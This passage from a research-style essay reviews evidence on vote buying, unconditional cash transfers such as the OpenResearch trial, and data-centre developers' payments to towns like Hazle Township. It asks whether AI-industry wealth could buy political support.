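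Lawson and Greene (2014) make a similar case about Mexico in *Making clientelism work*, arguing that norms of reciprocity increase voters' compliance. *Deep Politics*, an ethnography of two Mexican communities, describes networks that help residents solve everyday problems and also deliver votes. Residents took reciprocity for granted, so they regarded the networks as legitimate, and coercion was mostly unnecessary. This acceptance, built through repeated help, is closer to descriptive legitimacy than anything a gift before an election can produce.

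Once people expect gifts, withholding them can also lose votes. Finan and Schechter cite a study by Dunning and Stokes in which many Mexicans who initially favoured the PRI but received no gift voted for the opposition. Some payments may therefore keep existing supporters without winning new ones.

### Counting gifts that people don't admit to

Surveys can badly underestimate vote buying because people are reluctant to admit it. A list experiment lets them report it without identifying themselves. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless campaign activities, and the other sees the same list plus an offer of a gift for a vote. Respondents say how many items they experienced, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.80 items and the second 2.04, the difference of 0.24 implies that about 24% of people received an offer.

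*Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (Gonzalez-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues, 2012) used this method after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections and estimated that 24% of registered voters had received an offer. Only 2% said so when asked directly.

The method produces more honest answers but less precise estimates. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by one item, the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of 24% would run from about 12% to 36%. Respondents may also reveal the answers the method is meant to hide. Kao and Lust, in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, found that people in a three-country list experiment revealed their answers to individual items more than half the time.

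Americans may be more willing to sell their votes than the rarity of open vote buying suggests. In *Still for Sale*, Bahamonde (2022) used an online list experiment with 1,479 US voters in 2016 and estimated that about 25% would sell their vote for at least $418. The offer was hypothetical, and people may act differently when a real buyer asks them to break the law.

Even if $418 is the right price for a promised vote, each added vote would cost more. Suppose a buyer pays 100 willing sellers $418 each. If half of them already preferred the buyer's candidate, and half of the rest secretly vote as they would have anyway, the buyer gains 25 votes at $1,672 each. That is still far below the roughly $100,000 per added vote that the Polish child benefit implies at American incomes, partly because a vote buyer pays only people who agree to sell.

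### Campaigns against selling votes

Researchers have studied vote buying in São Tomé and Príncipe, the Philippines and Uganda using campaigns that weaken the bargain between vote buyers and sellers in randomly chosen places. If votes then change, the money was probably influencing them.

Before São Tomé's presidential election of July 2006, canvassers went door to door with a leaflet from the electoral commission explaining that vote buying was illegal, and urged people to vote according to their conscience. Vicente surveyed 1,034 people before and after the election in 50 areas, only some of which had the campaign. The campaign made vote buying somewhat less frequent, but it mainly made people think that the money had less influence.

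Green's summary of the experiment, *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, reports that turnout fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, while votes for the incumbent rose by nearly 4% and the opposition lost about as much. Vicente (2014), the published paper of the same title, concludes that vote buying increases participation and offsets the incumbent's advantage. The challenger had entered the race late, so a campaign against vote buying just before the election would have disrupted the challenger's purchases more than the incumbent's.

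The evidence on turnout and votes comes largely from what people told interviewers. In the 2007 version, official results also favoured the incumbent, but the effect was only borderline statistically significant. Self-reports can be badly misleading about this kind of intervention. *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Voter Behavior* describes an experiment in Benin in which survey answers suggested an effect but official records showed none.

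*Temptation in Vote-Selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 883 voters in Sorsogon City, in the Philippines, before the May 2013 local elections. Campaigns paid 250 to 500 pesos (about $6 to $12) for a vote for mayor or vice-mayor, but only 20 to 100 pesos for a city council vote. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group to promise not to take money, and another to promise to vote according to conscience even if they took it. Slightly more than half of each group agreed.

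The researchers recorded how often people voted for someone other than the candidates they had rated highest before the election, rather than asking people whether they had sold their votes.

| Voted against their earlier preference for | No promise requested | Asked to refuse money | Asked to follow conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor or vice-mayor | 26.4% | 27.1% | 33.7% |
| City council | 47.1% | 38.4% | 47.7% |
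| Any of these offices | 57.4% | 50.4% | 61.8% |

Asking people to refuse money reduced switching in the council race by 10.9 points after adjustment for differences between the groups. It had almost no effect in the other races, where buyers paid more. Dishonest answers probably don't explain the result, because people who were hiding broken promises from the interviewers should have done so at least as much for the more important offices.

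Hicken and colleagues suggest that the promise to follow one's conscience failed because it made people too confident, so they accepted money believing it would not affect them and then felt a pull towards the giver in the voting booth. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results. If it is correct, telling people to take a rich donor's money and vote as they please could leave some of them more exposed to the donor's influence.

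The Ugandan saying "eat widely, vote wisely" advises people to take politicians' gifts but vote as they think best. Before the February 2016 elections, civil society groups campaigned against vote buying in 1,427 Ugandan villages with leaflets, meetings and automated phone calls. They argued that a politician who has bought your vote will feel no duty to provide clinics or schools. The organisers wanted villages to reject all gifts, but villages were about twice as likely to resolve to "eat widely, vote wisely" as to refuse them.

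Blattman and colleagues surveyed 28,454 people and found that incumbents bought about as many votes as before, while challengers bought more. People in the campaign villages were about 10% more likely to receive a gift from a challenger, and the average value of challengers' gifts per person, including people who got nothing, rose by 20%.

Incumbents lost support anyway. In parishes where the campaign reached every voter, the president's vote share fell by about 3.2 points and that of sitting members of parliament by about 4.2. The survey and the official count gave similar estimates, but the official count is weaker evidence because its 95% range just includes zero. By 2021 the president was doing as well in the campaign areas as elsewhere.

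These losses do not show how many votes felt obligation had secured, because challengers also campaigned harder and spent more. Challengers' brokers saw a chance to win votes in villages that incumbents had dominated. Incumbents' brokers had a reason to keep quiet about the campaign, since a worried candidate might have moved money elsewhere. The share of people who took cash from one candidate and voted for another rose only from 12% to about 13%, and the increase was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

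The campaign in São Tomé helped the incumbent, while the one in Uganda hurt incumbents. Both results make sense if such campaigns most hurt whoever relies most on bought votes. In Uganda, that was the incumbents. Outside the campaign areas, 28% of people had received cash from them and 15% from challengers. None of the three experiments shows whether the price of a vote changed.

Vote buyers may also spend more when voters are better informed. In another Philippine experiment, *Buying Informed Voters*, researchers gave villagers flyers about a local development fund and the candidates' plans for it. Incumbents then bought more votes in those villages, and neither turnout nor the incumbents' vote share changed.

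### Elections where gifts made little difference

Outside these experiments, people who receive gifts often vote much like people who don't. *Do election handouts actually 'buy' votes?* (Guardado, 2018) summarises research by Guardado and Leonard Wantchékon on elections in Benin, Botswana, Kenya, Mali and Uganda. In four of these countries, between 29% and 46% of people reported being offered a gift. When the researchers compared similar people from the same political district, they found little difference in party choice between those who received gifts and those who didn't.

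Guardado gives two reasons. In 31 African countries, 82% of people thought it unlikely that anyone powerful could find out how they had voted. In Benin, most people who reported an offer had received offers from more than one party. If two parties pay the same voter, the voter can keep both gifts and vote as they prefer.

Guardado and Wantchekon later studied 17 African elections. Gifts were associated with higher turnout in only six, and Nigeria's 2003 election was the only one where they were associated with a visible advantage for one party. Gallego, Guardado and Wantchekon (2023), in a later article also called *Do gifts buy votes?*, added 20 Latin American elections and found that gifts were associated with higher turnout in 11 of the 37.

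Candidates may have other reasons to pay. Politicians in Benin told the researchers that gifts bring people to rallies and show that a candidate is a serious contender. Competition could also keep the practice going. *Electoral Handouts During Mexico's 2018 Elections* (Greene and Simpser, 2020) reports that nearly all parties in Mexico tried to buy votes. Even if a candidate gains nothing by matching a rival's gifts, being the only one who gives none might lose votes.

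These comparisons could miss real effects, though, because parties do not choose recipients at random. Suppose 70% of non-recipients vote, and a party pays people who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of voting. If the gifts raise that chance to 70%, both groups vote at the same rate, and the gifts appear to have no effect even though they raised recipients' turnout by 20 points. Guardado and Wantchekon think parties rarely target people in a way that would hide such an effect.

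In *The Machine Works*, Greene criticises how researchers measure the gifts, because many studies combine payments for voting, for staying at home and for switching sides. If one party pays 100 supporters to vote and another pays 100 opponents to stay away, both may succeed while average turnout stays the same.

The evidence that gifts raise turnout is somewhat better than the evidence that they change people's minds. A broker can see who turns up, and the drop in turnout in São Tomé suggests that money had been bringing some people to the polls.

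### What someone with an AI fortune could copy

None of these researchers studied payments from an AI company or founder, so applying their results to one requires inference. One difference is that a neighbour usually delivers a village gift, while a founder might send money to a million phones. This may matter less than it seems, because the Paraguayan villagers reciprocated with anonymous partners, and brokers were no more likely to pay people in their own social circle. Polish families also seem to have rewarded the politicians behind a benefit that the state paid to millions.

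Perceived intent may be the bigger obstacle. In the Paraguayan game, a player who sent a large amount gave up money he could have kept in order to benefit one other person. A billionaire who pays everybody $100 singles nobody out and would hardly notice the cost. Recipients who suspect that the money is meant to silence them may feel no obligation. A giver could try to make the payment seem more personal. Campaigns in Sorsogon City put each voter's name on a packet and attached a sample ballot showing who it came from, and an electronic payment could carry a personal message just as easily.

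Cheap data analysis might replace some of what brokers know. In the United States, official voter records show who voted and, in many states, which party people registered with, so a company would not need a local broker to find out. Better targeting could also save a lot of money. In a hypothetical case where a $100 gift changes the vote of 2% of recipients, each added vote costs $5,000. If software could pick out a group in which 6% would respond, the cost would fall to about $1,700. But none of these studies tested whether software can identify people who feel obliged by gifts. Even the Paraguayan brokers, who had known their neighbours for decades, were poor judges of generosity.

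AI could also converse in writing with each recipient individually for months, which no broker could do for a million people. No one knows whether recipients would feel indebted to a chatbot's owner.

A large scheme would be easier to detect than a village broker's payments, because transfers to a million phones leave records. Almost every country bans vote buying. Rivals could also respond with payments of their own. Some of the AI money in the 2026 midterms supported opposing sides, and if both sides paid the same voters, the gifts might cancel out, as they seem to have done in Benin.

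Ballot secrecy protects voters least when a payment depends on how a whole area votes. Suppose a founder promises every resident of a district $1,000 a year for as long as its representative supports the founder's company. The founder can decide whether to pay from the official result and the representative's record, without knowing how any individual voted. Each resident can still secretly vote against the representative, but will lose the money if enough neighbours do the same.

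## When the giver is not the government

Most of the payments described so far came from a government or a candidate, so grateful recipients could reward the giver with their votes. They could not do this for an AI company, which does not run for office. The closest test of how people respond to such a giver is an American experiment that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. In 2016 Altman suggested that new technology might make a universal basic income necessary and argued for a smaller trial first, according to Corinth and Mayhew (2026). He also founded OpenResearch, the non-profit laboratory that ran the experiment, according to The 19th (2024).

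### $1,000 a month from a non-profit

Between 2020 and 2023, non-profits gave 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people got $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. The analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, limited the study to people aged 21 to 40 and excluded anyone who might have lost housing or disability benefits by taking part. Recruiters offered "$50 or more" a month, so nobody signed up expecting $1,000. The researchers then sorted most participants into groups of three similar people and randomly chose one from each group to get $1,000 a month.

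Household income averaged a little under $30,000, so the payments raised it by about 40%. In the simple model of voters' choices, a rise of that size is worth ln(1.4), or about 0.34. That would be enough to win over even the firm opponent, whose dislike was 0.30, if the giver got all the credit.

It changed very little, according to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The table combines the paper's results with the summary in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* and figures that two of the researchers gave in an interview.

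| Outcome | Effect of getting $1,000 a month instead of $50 |
|---|---|
| Turnout, from official records | None detected |
| Political knowledge, activity and attention to news | None detected |
| Party loyalty | No significant change |
| Views on taxes, redistribution and help for the poor | Little change |
| Trust in institutions and support for democracy | No significant change |
| Feeling towards the state's governor, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warmer, by 1 to 3 points |
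| Feelings towards one's own and other racial groups, on the same scale | Warmer, by about 2 points |

The turnout result is the most informative, because it comes from official records and both states elected a governor in November 2022, while the money was still arriving. David Broockman, a political scientist on the team, called it a "pretty precise zero" on the podcast Why Is This Happening? By a rough calculation, if half of each group votes, a simple comparison with 3,000 people has a 95% range of about four percentage points either side of the estimate. Adjusting for whether people had voted before narrows the range, but a rise of a point or two could still have gone undetected.

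A larger rise was reasonable to expect. Americans with higher incomes vote more, and the recipients had more money and, because they worked slightly less, more free time. The trial ruled out an effect as large as the usual gap in turnout between people with different incomes. That gap probably comes more from upbringing and education than from money itself. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* supports this explanation. It found that unconditional payments to American families had no effect on whether the parents voted, but children from the poorer families voted more once they grew up. A three-year trial could not have detected such a delayed effect.

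Broockman contrasts the result with benefits that people attribute to government, such as Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund and Oregon's lottery for public health insurance. Studies of both found that turnout rose, perhaps because recipients realised they had a stake in what government does. The contrast is suggestive, but these programmes also differ from the OpenResearch payments in ways other than who paid. Oregon's lottery gave people insurance rather than cash, and every eligible Alaskan gets the dividend, so politicians campaign on it.

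The recipients did not even become more supportive of cash payments as a policy. In interviews, many said that the money had been good for them but that other people might waste it. When the researchers asked which policies would help most, they ranked cash below cheaper health care, education and housing. If anything, recipients came to value work more, and there were signs of greater support for work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. They may have wanted to show the interviewers that they were not lazy. Broockman also suggests that recipients credited themselves for how they used the money. If he is right, recipients who believe that their own hard work turned $1,000 a month into a better job have less reason to thank the donor.

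### Why recipients felt warmer towards their governor

The governors had not paid for the programme, and the researchers checked that recipients knew the money did not come from government. OpenResearch's tentative explanation is that recipients made the mistake described earlier of crediting whoever governs for their own good mood. The researchers had named this possibility in their plan before they saw any results, which makes it more credible than an explanation found afterwards. Ratings of racial groups also rose, which supports the explanation because recipients had no reason to thank a racial group for the money.

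But a good mood should help every incumbent, and OpenResearch's summary mentions a gain only for governors, even though the plan also included questions about the president and the mayor. The effect was larger in Illinois than in Texas, and larger under Democratic governors than under Republican ones, which mood alone does not explain. The researchers had said in advance that they would treat most differences between subgroups as exploratory, so these may be due to chance. The timing also fits the mood explanation poorly. In the same experiment's health study, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller and colleagues found no improvement in recipients' mental health after the first year, and the main political surveys began in the second.

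Recipients may have been polite. A person who has had $1,000 a month from a research project might give its interviewers friendlier answers about everybody, which would be hard to tell apart from a good mood. State government also had some part in the programme. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, said that the team had worked for years with partners to get a law passed in one state so that recipients would not lose other benefits. Few recipients probably knew about the law, but those who did had a small reason to think well of the state.

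The gain is also close to the smallest that a trial of this size could detect. If ratings typically differ by 25 points from person to person, the 95% confidence interval for a simple comparison extends about two points either side of the estimate.

A two-point rise on this scale also differs from a two-point rise in vote share, because someone who goes from 20 to 22 still dislikes the governor. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone above 50 voted for the governor, a two-point rise would gain the votes of 2% of recipients, at a cost of $600,000 per vote for each year of payments. That is six times the cost per vote implied by Poland's child benefit, adjusted to American incomes, and the governor would have paid none of it.

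### What the experiment did not test

The trial is good evidence that money from an unobtrusive private source does little to people's politics, but much weaker evidence about money from an AI company that wants something. The non-profits asked for no vote, permit or favour. They presented the payments as a gift from a non-profit and did not stand for anything recipients could support or oppose. For about the first two years of the trial, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Altman was not widely known outside the technology industry, and recipients would have had little reason to connect their money with AI.

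The researchers also did not plan to ask how recipients felt about the people behind the money. Their political questions cover the president, governor and mayor, both parties, Congress, the courts, state and city government and the news media, but not OpenResearch, its donors, Altman or technology companies. If recipients had become very fond of their benefactors, the political surveys would not have shown it. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether AI wealth can buy approval, and a later trial could close it with one extra question.

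Two features of the design would have hidden some effects even on the questions the researchers did ask. Both groups received money from the same source, so any goodwill that $50 a month could buy would appear in both and cancel out. The recipients were also scattered across about ten counties in each state. If every household in one town received $1,000 a month, neighbours would discuss it, local politicians would take positions on it, and the giver would become a public figure there. In their analysis plan, the researchers acknowledge that a dispersed sample cannot capture such effects and estimate that paying whole areas would cost billions of dollars.

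In the interviews, some recipients who were happy with the programme distrusted the idea of government running it. They liked that the money arrived on the third Wednesday of every month and that they did not have to keep proving they were eligible. An AI company that paid people reliably might therefore earn a reputation for competence that public agencies lack. The interviews do not cover whether that reputation would turn into support for the company's projects.

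### Two New Deal job programmes

If recipients reward governments more than they reward bystanders, it should matter how easily they can see who is paying. Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, tested this with two programmes that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration created in the 1930s to put the unemployed to work. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) hired people itself and paid them with government cheques. The Public Works Administration (PWA) paid private construction firms, which hired their own workers, and most of its money went on materials made in factories elsewhere. A steelworker could owe his job to the PWA without learning it, and the agency itself said that such workers "had no way of knowing".

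Democrats in Congress had backed both programmes and most Republicans had opposed them, so a worker who knew that the government was paying would also have known which party to thank. Recipients need to know both that the government is paying and which party is responsible before they can reward anyone at the polls.

Hamel used presidential elections from 1916 to 1944 to compare how each county's vote changed after the spending began. He compared counties only with others in the same state that had similar shares of Black, urban, unemployed and foreign-born residents. A county near the top of the range for WPA spending, at about $89 a resident, moved 1.46 percentage points further towards the Democrats than a county near the bottom, at about $10. PWA spending had no discernible effect. It also seemed to win votes before Hamel adjusted for the make-up of the population, but the adjustment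 removed about 90% of that effect, because the money had gone disproportionately to the kinds of place that were turning Democratic anyway.

The two programmes differed in other ways. The WPA mostly employed unskilled people who had been on relief, while the PWA's contractors paid most of their wages to skilled workers, who may have needed the job less. The PWA also spent less in the typical county, at $10 per resident compared with the WPA's $34, and many of the factory workers who benefited lived and voted elsewhere. Hamel accounted for this last difference by estimating the wages paid on site, and still found a smaller effect than for the WPA.

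He then looked only at school building in California, so that the jobs would be more alike. The WPA again appeared to win more votes, but with just 58 counties the difference between the programmes was not statistically significant. Places where the WPA had turned down school projects did not become more Democratic, so the jobs probably won the votes, rather than whatever led a town to apply for them.

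The state tax credits that Rendleman and Yoder studied seemed to win votes for governors at first, even though many people who claim such credits do not realise that the money comes from government. Hamel admits that this conflicts with his theory. But the early gain is doubtful, so the comparison of the New Deal programmes is the better guide.

In the PWA, money from a private donor, Altman, reached households through a laboratory and then through the non-profits that made the payments. If an AI company gave money to a state fund, which paid a contractor to run a programme, there would be even more steps between the company and the recipients. Each step makes it harder for a household to know whom to thank.

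### Politicians who take the credit

When recipients don't know who paid, someone else may claim they did. Foreign aid is like a donation from an AI company in that the money comes from an outsider nobody can vote for and goes to places where local politicians want to be re-elected.

In *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming*, Cruz and Schneider (2017) concluded that mayors in the Philippines used a World Bank development programme to improve their chances of re-election, even though they had little or no influence over where the money went. The programme had safeguards to prevent politicians from diverting funds, but a mayor can claim credit for a project without controlling its funding, for example by being photographed beside a new well. Philippine mayors also claimed credit for the national cash transfers described earlier, so the problem arises with both foreign donors and other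 levels of government.

In *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?*, Guiteras and Mobarak (2015) found that leaders can easily lose the credit they receive for aid they did not provide. They studied a sanitation programme in rural Bangladesh that offered randomly chosen communities information or subsidies for better latrines. Local leaders responded by spending more time in the communities that benefited, and residents there gave them more credit, even though the communities had been chosen by chance. Where households won subsidies in an open lottery, the winners thought no better of their leaders than the losers did. When the researchers later told some recipients that non-governmental organisations had run the programme with outside money, the leaders' extra credit disappeared.

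A donor who doesn't want to help the local mayor can therefore tell recipients where the money came from, which is cheap. The Bangladeshi results do not show that recipients then credit the donor, and people may just stop thanking the mayor.

### Staying quiet or being seen

A founder who gives anonymously, or through enough intermediaries, gets almost no gratitude. The evidence from Illinois and Texas suggests that the gift might make recipients slightly fonder of whoever governs, and the effect might be larger where politicians are good at claiming credit. Some donors would be content with this, because a governor who gains from a company's gift may return the favour with a permit or a tax break. The company then needs nothing from the voters, and it has bought an official's goodwill without getting the public's consent.

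A founder who puts their name on every payment can compete for the credit, but the name also prompts people to ask what the founder wants. In the simple model, a giver who gets all the credit could win over a poor, nearly undecided voter for about $510. If learning who the giver is doubles that voter's dislike, from 0.05 to 0.10, the price rises to about $1,050, the same as if the giver had lost half the credit instead. If the dislike rises further, the giver would have done better to stay anonymous.

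How much suspicion a real donor would meet is unknown, because none of these studies varied the giver's identity or apparent motive. It presumably depends on the circumstances. People have little reason to ask why a charity is paying for latrines, but they have an obvious reason to ask when a developer offers money to households beside its proposed data centre, or when a billionaire pays people to sign a political petition shortly before an election, as Elon Musk did in 2024.

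Donors can reduce suspicion by giving up control. They can hand the money to an independent non-profit, let a lottery choose the recipients and promise not to stop the payments. But recipients then have less reason to feel grateful to the donor, because a lottery chose them and a non-profit pays them.

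## What AI data centre developers have offered to towns

Data centre developers need planning permission, and many nearby residents don't want them to get it. Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre in their area, according to polling cited in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*. Developers have responded by offering money to towns, schools, fire departments and, in one Pennsylvania township, every household. These offers are real attempts to win local consent with money from the AI boom, although none was a controlled test.

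Much of this money is also compensation for noise, traffic or a lost view. A resident may think it fair to be paid for living beside a data centre and still vote against politicians who support the industry. Whether residents accept or refuse such a payment is therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies could buy political support.

### $10,000 for every household in Hazle Township

The property developer NorthPoint wants to build 15 data centre buildings for Amazon's cloud computing business on about 1,280 acres in Hazle Township, a former mining community in eastern Pennsylvania. In November 2025 the township's elected board of supervisors rejected the plan in front of more than 200 residents, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025). Food & Water Watch campaigns against such projects, but the local broadcaster WVIA (2026)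 also reported the 3–0 vote. NorthPoint appealed to the county court.

In May 2026, while that appeal was pending, NorthPoint made its first large offer: a $30 million fund to offset possible rises in electricity bills and pay for community projects, as described in The Dallas Post's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package*. In June it raised the total to $165 million. The township would get $7 million a year for 15 years, which could pay for a police force and reduce rubbish collection fees. Another $15 million would go to community projects, and about 4,500 households would get $10,000 each, or $45 million in total.

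NorthPoint would pay households when its first building received an occupancy certificate (official permission to use a finished building), not when the project was approved, according to Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household*. Residents would therefore live through at least part of the construction, which NorthPoint expects to take six years in all, before they received any money.

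In TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026), Brent Miles, NorthPoint's chief marketing officer, says he thought of the payment at a public hearing, as an answer to the question "What's in it for me?" But the households have no vote on the project. A judge ruled in May 2026 that the township's zoning hearing board must consider it as a special exception, a use the board allows only if it meets certain conditions. NorthPoint can gain from the offer only if residents stop objecting or press officials to approve the project.

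On 8 June, before NorthPoint announced the household payments, the supervisors suspended parts of the township's zoning rules for 180 days to write new ones for data centres. They were considering a county model that recommends a distance of at least 2,000 feet from homes, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*. NorthPoint told residents in a letter that its nearest building would be just over 1,500 feet from the closest house. It would probably have to change its plan if the township adopted the county's distance and applied it to this project.

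By 19 October a court order had stopped construction on the cleared land, but NorthPoint was still sending residents letters about the money. The suspension of the zoning rules was due to end around 5 December 2026. No household has been paid, because none of the buildings has opened.

### What residents said about the money

Many residents called the offer a bribe. eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026) reports that one of them, a retiree named Ed Negra, had received four letters about it when a reporter from the news agency AFP visited. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher, also called it a bribe and thought the sum trivial compared with what his own house might lose in value, but he acknowledged that $10,000 was "a lot of money" for a young couple living from one pay cheque to the next. One in six residents lives below the poverty line.

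These interviews are a poor guide to opinion across the township. Negra and Fasnacht live in Eagle Rock Resort, a gated community next to the site, as does Ed Parks, another objector quoted by TechSpot. Reporters seem to have spoken mostly to people with a lot to lose. TechSpot says some residents were interested in the money but names none of them, and eNCA quotes no supporter. Nobody appears to have polled the township before and after the offer.

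Neighbours might disagree about the payment because their losses could differ. It would cover a 4% fall in the value of a $250,000 house, but only a fifth of a 20% fall. A household several miles away might lose nothing. Parks accused NorthPoint of trying to "drive a wedge" between these groups.

Suppose 500 households near the site would each lose $50,000, and the other 4,000 would each lose $2,000. The total loss is $33 million, so $45 million could compensate everybody in full. But because every household gets the same $10,000, the 500 are still $40,000 worse off each, while the 4,000 are each $8,000 better off. If the township voted and everyone followed their financial interest, the project would win by eight to one, even though the 500 households it seriously harmed would vote against it.

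Hazle's median household income is about $60,000, so the payment equals two months' income. In the simple model of voters' choices, it is worth about 0.15. That would win over a nearly undecided voter whose dislike was 0.05. It would not win over a firm opponent whose dislike was 0.30, even if NorthPoint got all the credit. A promised payment may also be worth less than money already received, as it was with Poland's child benefit.

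NorthPoint offered the payment seven months after the supervisors had rejected the project, so the payment cannot have caused the original opposition. It might have made some opponents angrier and persuaded other residents to stay quiet, though those it persuaded would be the hardest for a reporter to find.

### Gifts in other towns

In Saline, Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave the city $10 million to improve its recreation centre. Hoplamazian, in *Want an animal shelter?*, reports that the gift came after it was clear their data centre would be built, so it did not buy permission. The neighbouring township had voted to block the project, but the developer sued, and the township settled in return for money for emergency services, farmland preservation and other local needs. Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, said the later gift was an obvious attempt to win people over, but he did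 not think it had changed many minds. Residents were still asking him to stop the project as construction continued.

Meta gave teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, bonuses of $50,000, according to Hoplamazian. The bonuses were five times the Hazle payment and went to people many parents know and trust. This approach might earn a company more goodwill than dividing the same money among all residents, but it could also annoy those left out. Hoplamazian does not report how the teachers or other residents reacted.

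A volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, refused $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a proposed data centre. The county also resisted Google's offer of a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes. Google then left the county out of the tax agreement and dealt with Sand Springs, the city that had annexed the land. A Google contractor later offered more money for county schools or infrastructure, but county commissioner Steve Talburt declined. Refusing the money gave the county little control over the project because Sand Springs was willing to negotiate.

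Some places have welcomed the industry without an offer of cash. In Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100 people, mayor Don Flaherty expects a data centre to increase the tax base from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years. Residents' energy bills have fallen, and the town is planning a better ambulance hall and a walking trail. But some rents have doubled, families have had to leave, and people can hear a constant hum at the edge of town. Flaherty thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, though he admits it may have been naive not to negotiate formally with the developer. His support doesn't show what residents think, especially those who have moved away.

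People who sell land to the industry have a much stronger reason to support it. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, a group representing 194 landowning families welcomed the approval of a 4,500-acre data centre district. The families hope to sell their land for $1.4 billion, according to Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026). That would average about $7.2 million per family, more than 700 times the Hazle payment. The money would be payment for property rather than a gift, but the prospect of it still gives the project organised local support.

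Developers and officials chose where to make each of these offers, so comparing the towns cannot show what effect the money had. A company may offer the most where it expects the most resistance. Towns with larger offers would then show stronger opposition, even if each offer had reduced it.

### Agreements with officials

Most of the large sums go to local governments, whose officials can accept them without residents' agreement. In November 2025 the city council of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, approved an agreement with the owners of two planned data centre campuses, although residents urged it to delay or reject the deal, according to LancasterOnline's *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement* (2025). The developers must pay $20 million into two community funds, use clean energy, hire locally, stay within limits on noise and water use, publish reports and follow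 a process for handling complaints. The agreement also covers what happens when the site closes.

A year later the council of Olyphant, another Pennsylvania town, voted 5–2 to settle a dispute with a developer and accept a $101 million benefits agreement. Residents had pleaded with the council not to (Bolus, 2026, *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*). The agreement left out the local school district. Within days a judge asked for clarification of the settlement and for the district to attend a hearing (Bolus, 2026, *Lackawanna County judge seeks clarification in settlement agreement*).

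It is hard to know how much the money mattered in Olyphant or in Saline's neighbouring township, because each settlement also ended a legal dispute. A small town might settle to avoid the cost of losing in court, even if it would have refused the money had there been no dispute.

Officials sometimes side against the developer. The board of Upper Merion, near Philadelphia, refused a data centre campus, and its vice-chairperson accused the developer of bullying the board, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. Data Center Watch, which tracks resistance to the industry, counted at least 75 US projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

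Anti-bribery laws also limit these bargains. Hoplamazian explains that local governments cannot easily accept a benefit explicitly in exchange for approving a project, but they can sign binding agreements about the project's likely harms, such as one that makes the developer pay for extra emergency services. A town that will have to protect a data centre can therefore justify accepting a new fire engine more easily than a new swimming pool. In Hazle, the $105 million for the township raises the bribery problem more directly than the household payments do, because the township's supervisors write the zoning rules.

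An informal promise may be unenforceable, and even a formal one can fail if the developer goes bankrupt or sells the project. NorthPoint calls its Hazle commitments binding. If they were not, its main reason to pay would be that it still needed the township's goodwill for the other 14 buildings.

Residents also need to be able to check what they are getting. In The Dalles, Oregon, officials said that revenue from data centres had limited a rise in water rates to 7% instead of 35%. But they had redacted the amounts of water from the agreements as trade secrets, and many people distrusted the deal, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Residents can verify a cheque more easily than a smaller rise in a bill, which may partly explain why NorthPoint added a cheque to its offer.

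### What voters decided without a cash offer

In 2026, residents of two towns voted on data centres or the tax breaks for them. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, about 66% backed a measure giving voters a say over tax breaks for large developments. In Monterey Park, California, 86% backed a ban on data centres.

Neither vote tested a cash offer. A Port Washington resident could have supported the measure to bargain for better terms, while intending to approve a project later. The Monterey Park result is clearer evidence of opposition, but the ballot did not offer residents anything in exchange for accepting data centres. If a quarter of the ban's supporters had switched sides for $10,000, it would still have passed with about 64% of the vote. More than two in five would have had to switch to defeat it.

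### When offering money lowers support

Offering people money can make them less willing to accept a project. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village being considered as a nuclear waste site, and 50.8% said they would accept it. The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if every resident received a yearly payment of about $2,200 to $6,500. Only 24.6% said yes. The researchers made a higher offer to those who refused, and only one person accepted. In a second group of Swiss communities, acceptance fell from 41% to about 27%.

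Frey and Oberholzer-Gee published these results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They argue that many residents had been willing to host the waste out of civic duty, and that the payment weakened this motive by turning a duty into a transaction. However, the offers were hypothetical, and the same people answered both questions. Some may have refused the money hoping to get more, or because they didn't want an interviewer to think they could be bought.

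In 1994 the village voted to approve the real project, even though the developer had by then offered it large yearly payments. A project can therefore win a vote even if the offer of payment was unpopular in a survey, though this result does not show that the money won the vote.

Compensation seems to work better for less frightening projects. Howard Kunreuther and Doug Easterling (1996) concluded in *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities* that it can help win acceptance for facilities such as landfills, particularly if residents believe the facilities are safe, but is much less effective for nuclear waste. A data centre is probably closer to a landfill in this respect. Hazle's residents are also unlikely to see hosting one for Amazon as a civic duty, so the payment put less goodwill at risk than in Switzerland. It could still offend people who think their consent should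 not be for sale.

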